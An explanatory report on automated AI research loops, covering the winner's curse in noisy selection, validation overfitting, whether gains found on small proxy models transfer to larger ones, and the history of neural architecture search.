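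Noise also affects the number of discoveries. Half of the candidates in this example would score above the baseline, but about 35% of those would actually be no better than it. That share stays the same however long the search runs, so false hits make the line of discoveries steeper but keep it straight.

If most candidates are worse than the baseline, their scores should shrink towards the candidates' average true effect, which is below zero, instead of towards zero. With an average true effect of −1 point and the same variances, a candidate that measures 1 point better than the baseline has an expected true effect of $-1 + 0.2 \times 2$, or −0.6 points. A loop that kept this candidate would probably reduce performance.

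### The noise in ASI-Arch's scores

Xu and colleagues tested the 20-million-parameter models on 500 questions from each benchmark. At an accuracy near 40%, the standard error on one benchmark is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 500}$, or about 2.2 points. Their published score for this size averages seven benchmarks, which reduces the error to $2.2/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.8 points. Seed noise adds to this error.

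Testing two designs on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect it. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points if the designs were tested on separate questions, but about 0.8 if they answered the same questions and exactly one was right on a fifth of them.

Many of the leads are no larger than that. The paper gives separate scores at this size for 100 of the 105 discoveries. Of these, 52 are within 0.8 points of Gated DeltaNet, including seven that score below it. Two designs each lead it by 0.03 points, which is one question out of 3,500.

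The shrinkage formula gives a rough idea of how informative these scores are. The 100 leads have a standard deviation of 0.98 points. If the designs' errors were independent, only about 30% of that variance would reflect real differences between designs. If designs disagreed on a fifth of the questions, as in the example above, about 70% would. Seed noise would lower both estimates. Both also cover only designs that passed the later test, so the fraction for all 1,773 candidates could differ.

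Two features of ASI-Arch limit this problem. First, its screening also used training loss, which is much less noisy because the loss at the final training step averages over about 500,000 tokens. All 100 designs had a lower loss than Gated DeltaNet. Second, the team retrained the promising designs at 340 million parameters and scored them on the full benchmarks, and a design that was lucky in its first training run would not necessarily be lucky again.

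Chance can also distort the baseline score. Xu and colleagues give a single score for the baseline, Gated DeltaNet, at 340 million parameters. If that score was half a point too low, every design's lead is half a point too large, and testing more designs wouldn't reveal the error. Correcting it would remove only eight of the 105 discoveries.

Results from the final models, which have 1.3 billion parameters, help to check whether the search had adapted to its own benchmarks. The five finalists led DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks the search used, but by only 0.29 on new ones. The winner's curse would produce this pattern. But Mamba2, which the search didn't select, dropped even more, from 0.71 points above DeltaNet to 0.13 below it. Much of the fall could therefore come from something that affects both comparisons, such as DeltaNet doing unusually well on the new benchmarks.

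The pattern reverses when Mamba2 is the baseline. The finalists lead it by 0.06 points on the benchmarks used in the search and by 0.42 on the new ones, whereas selection would produce a larger lead on the search benchmarks. These margins are too small to show how much selection inflated the finalists' scores.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Researchers can measure the winner's curse directly with small language models, because repeating a whole search many times takes little compute. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction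 often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting.

A version of the shrinkage formula predicted how much of the winner's lead over the other candidates would remain on new items. Across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 items, the predicted fraction was off by an average of 0.064. With 16-item test sets, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained on new items.

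Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting the runs for their main study, which covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each setup. With 16 test items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the excess was only 1 to 5 points. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, the larger set also produced better instructions, raising the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On school mathematics problems, the larger set made no clear difference.

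A strong starting point makes the problem worse, because there is less real improvement to find. Hu and Tang restarted the loop from an instruction that already worked well, using a newer Qwen model and four runs per task. With 16 items, the measured gain on TREC was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points. On sorting bank customers' queries, the measured gain was 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy didn't change. A loop that tries to improve on the state of the art is in a similar position, though it usually has far more test data.

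An exaggerated score doesn't necessarily mean the search went badly. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published system for improving prompts. With 16 validation items, it appeared to gain 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2. With 256 items, the measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points, but the real gain was about the same as with 16. Scoring each candidate on more items left less of the budget for finding new candidates. In a longer version of the test, GEPA's pool contained 91 programs with the small validation set and nine with the large one, and the real gains were again similar.

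Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, counted how many accepted changes were false. Their agent edited a program that classifies types of forest cover, with up to eight proposed changes in each of 200 rounds. They ran every acceptance rule 30 times and called a change false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples. These are some of the results when 2,000 examples guided the search:

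| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if above the current one | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Separate significance test for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Error allowance split evenly over all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE, the paper's method | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The simplest rule and REUSE reached almost the same true accuracy, but the simplest rule accepted four times as many changes, 13 per run. Only about 2.5 of those 13 were false, so most of the extra changes were small but real improvements. The number of accepted changes can therefore differ fourfold between two searches that made nearly equal progress.

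REUSE addresses three causes of false discoveries: picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, testing for hundreds of rounds creates more chances for a lucky result, and reusing the same examples lets later candidates adapt to them. It tells the agent only whether it accepted a change, not the change's score. It also requires more evidence for acceptance as the number of possible sequences of decisions so far grows. This guarantees, at a chosen error level, that every accepted change in the whole run is a real improvement.

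The guarantee makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose the error level is 5%, the test set has 2,000 examples, and a change to the program switches a tenth of its answers between right and wrong. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the change needs a true gain of about 2.7 points to pass reliably in round 1. In round 100, after three accepted changes, it needs about 6.0 points. A test set of 10,000 examples would lower the gain needed in round 100 to about 2.7 points.

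With small test sets, strict rules can do more harm than good. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 items, using a standard significance test instead of keeping the best score lost 7.4 points of real improvement on TREC for one model and 12.3 for the other. None of the rules they tested reliably beat keeping the best score over a whole run.

When the leading candidates are too close to separate, the total score is a poor reason to choose between them. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an agent improving the wildfire component of an ecosystem model. Its two best candidates had global scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference within the noise. The higher-scoring one reduced the ecosystem model's score in a northern forest region by 0.086, the other by only 0.004. A separate language model reviewed the regional results and rejected the top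 scorer. This happened in one clean run, which is not enough to estimate how often a near-tie hides such a difference.

### When gains carry over to new data

Results on machine-learning benchmarks have held up better than years of reuse might suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* summarises the main evidence. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. That same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public rankings of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle with the final rankings on separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

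The paper's own experiments extend this finding to automated research. Claude agents worked on eight datasets, including images, text and tables, for up to several hundred iterations per task. Validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout. In another test, a fresh agent received the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 32 tokens, but not the validation data. It matched the original agent's result to within a 5% margin at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The paper's explanation is that successful methods tend to be short combinations of familiar choices, which leave little room to encode the quirks of a particular validation set.

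To test this explanation, the team also tried to cause overfitting. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents with short descriptions reproduced none of these 38 results and failed to reproduce six of the other 64.

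The amount of test data explains much of the contrast with Hu and Tang's loops. Most of the eight validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 points with 5,000 examples and 7.5 points with 16. A large test set makes $V$ small in the shrinkage formula, so nearly all of a typical gain is real. Smaller true differences between candidates require more test data, so ASI-Arch's 3,500 questions are a doubtful basis for ranking designs that differ by less than a point.

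Gains can also hold up on one group of tasks and disappear on another. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve models for 36 prediction tasks from three benchmark collections. After each search, the team froze the winning version, retrained it and scored it once on test data that the search had never used. On one collection, changes to the model code improved validation performance by 4.1% but test performance by only 0.3%, which the team attributes to selecting a lucky version. On another, adding outside data improved validation performance by 2.2% but worsened test performance by 1.9%, probably because the new data differed from the benchmark's.

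Other improvements held up on the test data. Ning and colleagues used validation scores to choose the best kind of change for each task, and the chosen versions gained 1.3%, 1.1% and 4.2% on the three test collections. More validation data would have helped with the version that scored well by chance, but not with the unsuitable outside data, because a larger sample doesn't correct for a difference in source.

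Finance offers a clean test because later market data did not exist when the ideas were published. In *From Search to Research*, agents turned 50 published ideas into formulas for ranking Chinese shares, using market data up to June 2024. A separate program scored the formulas on data from July 2024 to July 2026 without showing the agents the results. All nine models scored higher after ten iterations than after three. Claude Opus 5's Sharpe ratio (a portfolio's average return divided by its volatility) rose from 2.01 to 2.66. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved overall, but its ratio fell from 1.17 to 1.05 between the sixth and tenth iterations.

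For three of the models, the team also compared one ten-iteration search with five separate two-iteration searches, choosing the best of the five by its score on the earlier data. The formulas chosen from the short searches did better on the later data for all three models. Picking the best of five involves much less selection than picking the best of hundreds, so this is only modest evidence about long searches. The newer models' training data may also have included information about the test period.

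The largest apparent case of overfitting comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark of Kaggle competitions. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues found that the share of agents' attempts that won medals would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if each final entry had been chosen by test score instead of validation score. This gap overstates what a better selection method could achieve, because choosing by test score also rewards good luck on the test.

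In a follow-up, *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe how bugs could inflate validation scores, software could misread an agent's output, and random changes in the data split could favour weaker candidates. Their agent uses the same split for every candidate and never sees the labels used for scoring. It uses one part of the data to guide the search and another to pick the winner. On 30 competitions, its average position on the leaderboard rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72, whereas earlier agents had tended to get worse in long searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, rather than memorised data, caused the earlier overfitting. If so, better measurement can recover some of the gains from compute that earlier searches seemed to lack.

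### What the remedies cost

Repeating each trial with new random seeds reduces the noise but leaves fewer runs for testing other candidates. In the invented example, 100 runs could test 100 candidates once or 25 candidates four times. The winner's true gain would average 0.56 points in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so repetition would find a better candidate and score it more accurately. Testing more candidates finds a better one when real differences are large relative to the noise. If true gains had a standard deviation of 1 point and noise had one of 0.5, the winner's true gain would average 2.2 points from testing 100 candidates once and 1.9 from testing 25 four times. Repeated training doesn't remove luck with the test questions unless the questions change too.

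Retesting only the finalists usually takes less compute. ASI-Arch's runs at 340 million parameters took about 10,000 GPU-hours for between 150 and 400 designs, or 25 to 67 GPU-hours each. Training all 105 discoveries twice more would take roughly 5,000 to 14,000 GPU-hours, on top of the 20,000 the project used. Ten more runs of Gated DeltaNet would take at most about 700 GPU-hours and would greatly reduce the seed noise that all the comparisons share.

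A locked test set must stay unused until the search is over, and it takes data that could have gone into training or guiding the search. AIRA2 sets aside 20% of its labelled examples, half to guide the search and half to choose the winner. Even a small set can correct much of the exaggeration. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using a tenth as many evaluations as the search. Detecting a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred items.

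Reporting every trial takes almost no extra compute. Readers can then estimate $T$ by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of all the scores, and use it to shrink the winner's gain. Hu and Tang tried a similar correction on records from loops that had run with 256 test items, using the results on only 16 of those items. The correction brought the winners' average lead over the other candidates within 0.6 points of its held-out value, down from a gap of 5.0 points. Estimates from a single run were much less precise. The correction also doesn't cover the bias that builds up when a loop keeps reusing the same items, which still takes unused data to measure.

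## Whether results found on small models hold on large ones

Retesting a winner on fresh data shows whether its lead was luck, but even a real lead can disappear in a larger model. When an advantage found at one scale or on one task holds at another, researchers say it transfers. A laboratory gains little from a thousand discoveries on small proxy models if few of them transfer to the models it uses.

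ASI-Arch shows how much compute can be saved by testing ideas on small models first. Its screening models had 20 million parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens of text, while its final models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens. By the common rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, each final model took about 975 times as much compute as a screening model. The 1,773 screening experiments took about 10,000 GPU-hours, so running them all at the final scale would have taken up to ten million. The true figure is probably lower, because very small models leave much of a GPU idle, but it would still be far more than most research groups have.

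### How a lead disappears

Two methods can perform equally well in a small run but scale differently, as in this invented example. Let $C$ be the compute, in multiples of the proxy run, and suppose the old method's loss is $2 + 2C^{-0.10}$, where the first 2 is loss that no amount of compute removes. A search finds two new methods that have the same loss at the proxy scale. The steady method's loss is $2 + 1.8C^{-0.10}$, and the fading method's loss is $2 + 1.8C^{-0.08}$.

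| Compute | Old method | Steady method | Fading method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| 10 | 3.59 | 3.43 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.04 |
| 10,000 | 2.80 | 2.72 | 2.86 |

The fading method's curve crosses the old method's at about 194 times the proxy compute, and beyond that point the fading method produces worse models. The steady method's lead in loss also shrinks, from 0.20 to 0.08, but the method stays just as useful, because at every scale the old method would need 2.9 times as much compute to match it. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, is a better measure of transfer than the gap in loss. For the fading method, it drops from 2.9 at the proxy scale to 1.8 at ten times the compute and 1.1 at a hundred times.

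Real curves can cross because the new method only helps undertrained models. A widely used guideline, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Stopping well short of this favors methods that learn quickly at the start, even if others would have caught up later. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) saw many training methods improve quickly and then flatten. Some of the methods' loss curves crossed several times in one run as the learning rate, the size of each update to the model, fell towards the end.

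A new component may also help a small model do something that a larger model can do without it. ASI-Arch's screening models had 8 layers, and its 340-million-parameter models had 24, each four times as wide. For example, an extra path that passes information between neighbouring words could help the 8-layer model a lot, while the 24-layer model might learn to pass that information through its ordinary layers.

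Settings tuned for small runs can also produce results that don't hold on large ones. One example is Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most new compute into bigger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work that traced the error to three causes: the models were small, the parameter counts left out the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and every run had a warm-up period of the same length, which takes up a larger share of a short run. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, their recipe and the Chinchilla recipe are about equally efficient, and they diverge only at larger scales.

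### ASI-Arch's designs at two sizes

The July 2025 version of the ASI-Arch paper lists scores for its state-of-the-art designs at both 20 million and 340 million parameters. These are the averages for the roughly 100 designs with usable scores at both sizes. Leads are measured against Gated DeltaNet, and a rank correlation of 1 would mean the designs ranked in the same order at both sizes.

| Measure | Average lead at 20M | Average lead at 340M | Rank correlation |
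|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.164 | 0.050 | 0.43 |
| Benchmark accuracy (points) | 1.06 | 1.35 | −0.05 |

The average design's lead over Gated DeltaNet in loss shrank by about 70% between 20 million and 340 million parameters. Some shrinkage is normal even for a method with a steady advantage, but this looks like more. At 20 million parameters, the average design's loss was 3.6% lower, equivalent to about 2.1 times the compute under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues. At 340 million, it was 1.4% lower, equivalent to about 1.3 times. Both conversions are rough, because the law assumes a good balance between model size and the amount of training text.

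The order changed as well. ContentSharpRouter's lead fell from 0.255 at the small size to 0.054 at the middle size, while FusionGatedFIRNet's fell from 0.145 to 0.072, which put it ahead. FusionGatedFIRNet also had the lower perplexity of the two at 1.3 billion parameters, so for this pair the middle size was a better predictor than the small one. A rank correlation of 0.43 corresponds to putting about 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing.

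Among these designs, the small models' benchmark scores did not predict the large models' scores. HyenaMAFR had the largest lead at 20 million parameters, 4.09 points, but its lead at 340 million was 1.28, almost exactly the average. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter's lead grew from 0.43 points to 2.48. Noise must explain part of this. But even if half of the variation in the small models' scores were noise, the correlation between small and large models' scores would still be about 0.7 if results transferred perfectly.

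Selection explains more of why the correlations are weak. Xu and colleagues listed only designs that passed at both sizes, and this kind of filter lowers correlations. If small-run and large-run losses had a correlation of 0.8 across all 1,773 candidates, and the team had promoted the 150 with the lowest small-run loss, the correlation among those 150 would be only about 0.47. The real selection also used benchmark scores and an AI judge's opinion, so a design with a mediocre benchmark score needed some other strength to pass. The weak correlations therefore don't show that the small runs were useless for rejecting bad designs.

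The same filter distorts the average shrinkage in opposite directions. The winner's curse exaggerates the leads at 20 million parameters, which makes the shrinkage look too large. Leaving out every design that failed to beat Gated DeltaNet at 340 million removes the worst cases, which makes it look too small. Because loss is measured precisely, the omission probably affects it more than the winner's curse does, and the average promising candidate may have kept less than 30% of its lead in loss. The omission may also explain how the average benchmark lead could rise.

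The larger test had another weakness. Xu and colleagues increased model size but kept the training text at 1 billion tokens. The small models were therefore trained on about 50 tokens per parameter, but the larger ones were trained on only about 3, far below the Chinchilla guideline of 20. A design that merely learns faster at the start could do well in that test. The five finalists, with 1.3 billion parameters each, were trained on about 12 tokens per parameter and still had lower perplexity than DeltaNet on Wikipedia text.

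The design rules that Xu and colleagues drew from their discoveries transferred unevenly to other families of models. GLA gained far more than Mamba2 or HGRN2, but it started more than two points behind them. All the models had 340 million parameters, so the test doesn't show whether the rules transfer to larger ones. Xu and colleagues think the rules fit GLA better because it resembles DeltaNet, and because the other two already have components that the rules partly duplicate. If the second explanation is right, the rules mostly help designs without those components catch up with designs that have them.

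### How often small runs pick the right winner

A study that trains every candidate at every size does not leave out the failures. *DataDecide* (2025) does this for training data, using 25 collections of text and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It tests all the models on ten tasks. Rankings of the collections based on 150-million-parameter models agreed with those based on billion-parameter models for about 80% of pairs.

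Under a normal distribution, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. If a team used its small runs to pick the best collection, its choice would on average improve on a typical collection by about 81% as much as a perfect choice would. The same calculation for loss among the ASI-Arch designs that passed its filters gives about 45%. The comparison is unfair to ASI-Arch, because its listed designs had already passed two filters and were much alike, but a team choosing between finalists faces the same difficulty.

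The choice of benchmark also affects how well small runs predict large ones. *DataDecide* finds that results on ARC, a set of school science questions, take much less compute to predict than results on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, and that results on SocialIQA are hard to predict at every size. ASI-Arch averaged all three into the score that guided its search.

### What happened to changes that people designed

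Long before automated research loops, researchers had doubts about whether results transfer. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested many published modifications to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, in a single codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did help were mostly either minor changes or developed in that same codebase, so an advantage could disappear in a different codebase even at the same model size. In 2022, Tay and colleagues compared how ten designs improved with scale and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another.

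Wen and colleagues compared AdamW, the standard optimiser (the algorithm that updates a model's parameters during training), with ten alternatives, including Lion, which was found by an automated search. Other papers had claimed that alternatives reached the same loss up to twice as fast as AdamW, or occasionally three times as fast. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser separately, one setting at a time, and found no speed-up above about 1.4 times. Much of the difference came from poorly tuned AdamW baselines. In a popular recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

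The remaining advantage also shrank as the models grew. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, they no longer improved benchmark scores over AdamW. After training on 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% and the model trained with Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 66.98%. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

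Muon's later history doesn't fit that forecast neatly. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024, after it had set records in a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model as quickly as possible. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, though it had to add a clipping step to keep training stable. The choice of Muon suggests that Moonshot's engineers still expected a benefit far above 7 billion parameters, but the training run wasn't a controlled comparison with AdamW.

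The amount of training text may account for some of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues found that the speed-up from Muon and similar optimisers grew with the amount of text per parameter but shrank with model size, and companies often train on much more text than the Chinchilla guideline recommends. Muon was the best of the group at one to four times the guideline, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Batch size, the amount of text used for each update, may also cause reversals. Semenov and colleagues used much smaller batches in their most heavily tuned tests, and two other optimisers beat Muon there.

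These results make a single speed-up figure hard to interpret, but they don't rule out prediction. Wen and colleagues identified the settings whose best values change with scale and fitted a formula for those values using models of up to about 500 million parameters. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search. A team that predicts settings this way can at least avoid reusing a small model's learning rate on a large one.

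Gundlach and colleagues studied a longer period and found that many small changes remain useful as models grow. They compared a modern Transformer with a version in which they reversed four changes made since 2017, including the way the model represents word order. At sizes from about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, the two improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the modern version's advantage stayed close to constant. This doesn't contradict the shrinking speed-ups of newer optimisers, because the two studies tested different changes and their model sizes don't overlap.

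By contrast, the biggest historical gain, which came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, grew with scale. Many language models before the Transformer were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the loss that no model can remove and measured how much compute each design needed to reach a given remaining loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times.

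Extending this to 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times since the LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the move to the Chinchilla recipe a factor of 3.7, which together account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. These figures are much less certain than the measurements, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

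Such a history is bad news for searches at a proxy scale. A small run may correctly measure a modest change while badly underestimating the next Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme version of the idea, in which capability is

$$\min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the training compute. If $T$ is 10 and $A$ is 100, doubling $A$ changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of better algorithms. If $T$ is 1,000, doubling $A$ doubles capability.

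The paper also offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing and they were looking for ways to use it. If so, large gains need not depend on scale, and a different research effort could have found methods that help small models just as much. But a loop that screens everything at 20 million parameters would then tend to find methods suited to models of that size.

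Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains from different changes overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but together the changes delivered 7.9 times. A list of discoveries that each beat the same baseline therefore overstates what a laboratory would gain by combining them, even if every discovery holds on large models.

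### Automated searches that moved to a larger scale

Some automated searches have changed scale partway through. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks to improve an unusual image classifier. The agent tested about 100 ideas, one at a time, and kept each change that improved accuracy. It started with models of 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten kinds of object. It then moved to models of 22 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds, and finally to models of about the same size on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

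Three training settings reversed their effect between the first two stages:

| Setting | Effect on CIFAR-10, 5.8M (points) | Effect on CIFAR-100, 22M (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on blends of two images | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Making the correct labels slightly uncertain | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| No longer skipping layers at random during training | +0.46 | −0.60 |

The agent reused its old settings on the larger model and didn't recheck them until people told it to. But the dataset changed along with the model size, so the reversals can't be attributed to size alone. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the first two reversals mainly to the larger number of categories. The 0.13-point effect is also smaller than the sampling error of about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

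The agent found new improvements much less often on ImageNet, succeeding in only 2 of 18 attempts, compared with 32% on CIFAR-100. If its true success rate had stayed at 32%, the chance of two or fewer successes would have been about 4%. The two successes raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, and the final model had 20% more parameters than the one it replaced. The design the agent had developed on the smaller benchmarks did work on ImageNet, reaching 79.00% with longer training, though Safdar and Saadeldin say this was below the state of the art.

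Karpathy's autoresearch is a more encouraging case. The agent tuned *nanochat*, his small language-model project, where a 12-layer model trains in about five minutes. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy cut a larger model's training time by 11% by applying the agent's 20 improvements. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the larger model had 24 layers and that the time it needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

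The kind of changes the agent made probably helped its results transfer to larger models. It found that a missing multiplier had left the model's attention too spread out, and that a set of parameters had no regularisation, the usual safeguard against extreme values. These repairs should help at many sizes. The agent also adjusted weight decay and other optimiser settings, which are more likely to depend on scale. But nanochat calculates most settings from the number of layers, and its guidelines require every change to work at all depths, so the project was unusually well prepared for transfer.

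The result still covers only a small range. Matching GPT-2 takes about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and the largest runs by Wen and colleagues, at 1.2 billion parameters, took about 35 times as many. The gain was also modest compared with what people had achieved on the same project. Earlier in March 2026, switching to a better dataset had alone cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

Karpathy expects large laboratories to have agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This takes far less compute than testing every idea at the largest scale. A laboratory could test 1,000 ideas at the proxy scale, the best 100 with ten times the compute each, the best 10 with a hundred times and the winner with a thousand times. Each stage would use as much compute as 1,000 proxy runs, so the total would be 4,000 runs' worth instead of a million.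 In the invented example, the fading method would look good in the first stage but have almost no lead by the third.

Promotion doesn't help a method that does badly at the proxy scale. Suppose another method's loss follows $2 + 2.05C^{-0.12}$. At the proxy scale its loss is 4.05, worse than the old method's 4.00, so the search rejects it. With a thousand times the compute, its loss would be 2.895, slightly better than even the steady method's 2.902. To estimate how many such methods they lose, researchers could also train a random sample of rejected candidates at the larger size. For ASI-Arch, training 20 of them at 340 million parameters would take roughly 500 to 1,300 GPU-hours.

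## How earlier automated searches have held up

Automated searches for better AI methods are about a decade older than the current research agents, so other groups have had years to retest the early results on larger models and decide whether to use them. The longest record is in neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program looks for good network designs within a search space that people have defined. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023), the idea dates from the late 1980s but attracted wide attention only after a 2016 Google paper.

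### A network that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, called the controller, to design others. For an image classifier, the controller chose the size and number of filters in each layer and which earlier layers fed into it. It made these choices one at a time, much as a language model produces words. The system then built the network, trained it for 50 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on 5,000 validation images.

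The controller learned from a reward based on that accuracy. Suppose that it has produced $m$ designs, that $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the choices behind a design, that $R_k$ is the reward for design $k$, and that $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The controller's parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

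Choices that led to above-average designs become more likely, and choices that led to below-average ones become less likely.

The search trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs and tried 12,800 designs. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same group, gives the duration as 28 days. That is about 540,000 GPU-hours, or 27 times what ASI-Arch used, though on much slower hardware.

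The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, compared with 3.74% for DenseNet, a similar network designed by people. A more efficient version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46%. People decided where to put the best network's pooling layers, which shrink the image, and tuned its training settings after the search. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

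A second search produced a recurrent cell, the component that carries information from one word to the next in models such as LSTMs. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, which was 3.6 better than the previous record.

Eight months later, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested that cell against ordinary LSTMs in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, using an automatic tuner to find good training settings for both. The table compares models of equal size and depth, and lower scores are better.

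| Test | Tuned LSTM | Tuned searched cell |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| Wikitext-2 (perplexity) | 65.9 | 69.8 |
| Enwik8 (bits per character) | 1.30 | 1.33 |

The searched cell tied on the dataset that had guided its search and lost on the other two. Melis and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to the Penn Treebank, but they didn't try deeper versions of it on Wikitext-2. They also found that an LSTM, the older design, improved by more than nine points with better tuning and regularisation, from the perplexity of 69.0 that an earlier paper had reported for one of similar size. The search had been credited with an improvement of only 3.6 points.

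### Cells and evolution

Later searches used less compute and produced stronger results. Zoph and colleagues searched only for a cell, a small block of layers that the network repeats many times, and set the outer structure by hand. The search ran on CIFAR-10 and took 500 GPUs four days, or 48,000 GPU-hours. The team then stacked more copies of the best cell to build a network for the much larger ImageNet.

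The proxy-scale result transferred to ImageNet. The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation. An unpublished human design had matched that accuracy but needed nearly twice as much computation as NASNet.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of architecture mattered less than a training trick called cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image. Without cutout, the large NASNet had an error of 2.97%, slightly worse than the 2.86% of a human-designed network of similar size. With cutout, NASNet's error was 2.40% and the human-designed network's was 2.56%. Cutout lowered NASNet's error by 0.57 percentage points, compared with its final lead of 0.16 points.

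Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) searched the same space with an evolutionary algorithm in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. Their method starts with a population of 100 random designs. At each step it draws 25 of them, copies the most accurate, makes one random change to the copy and trains it. The new design then replaces the oldest one in the population, so a design that scored well once by luck can't stay for the whole search. Each search trained 20,000 small networks, which took 450 GPUs about a week, or roughly 76,000 GPU-hours.

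The team ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under identical conditions, which was unusually careful for the time. Evolution improved fastest early on, and both evolution and reinforcement learning finished with more accurate networks than random search. The winning design, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet at a size comparable to NASNet's, and a larger version set a record of 83.9%.

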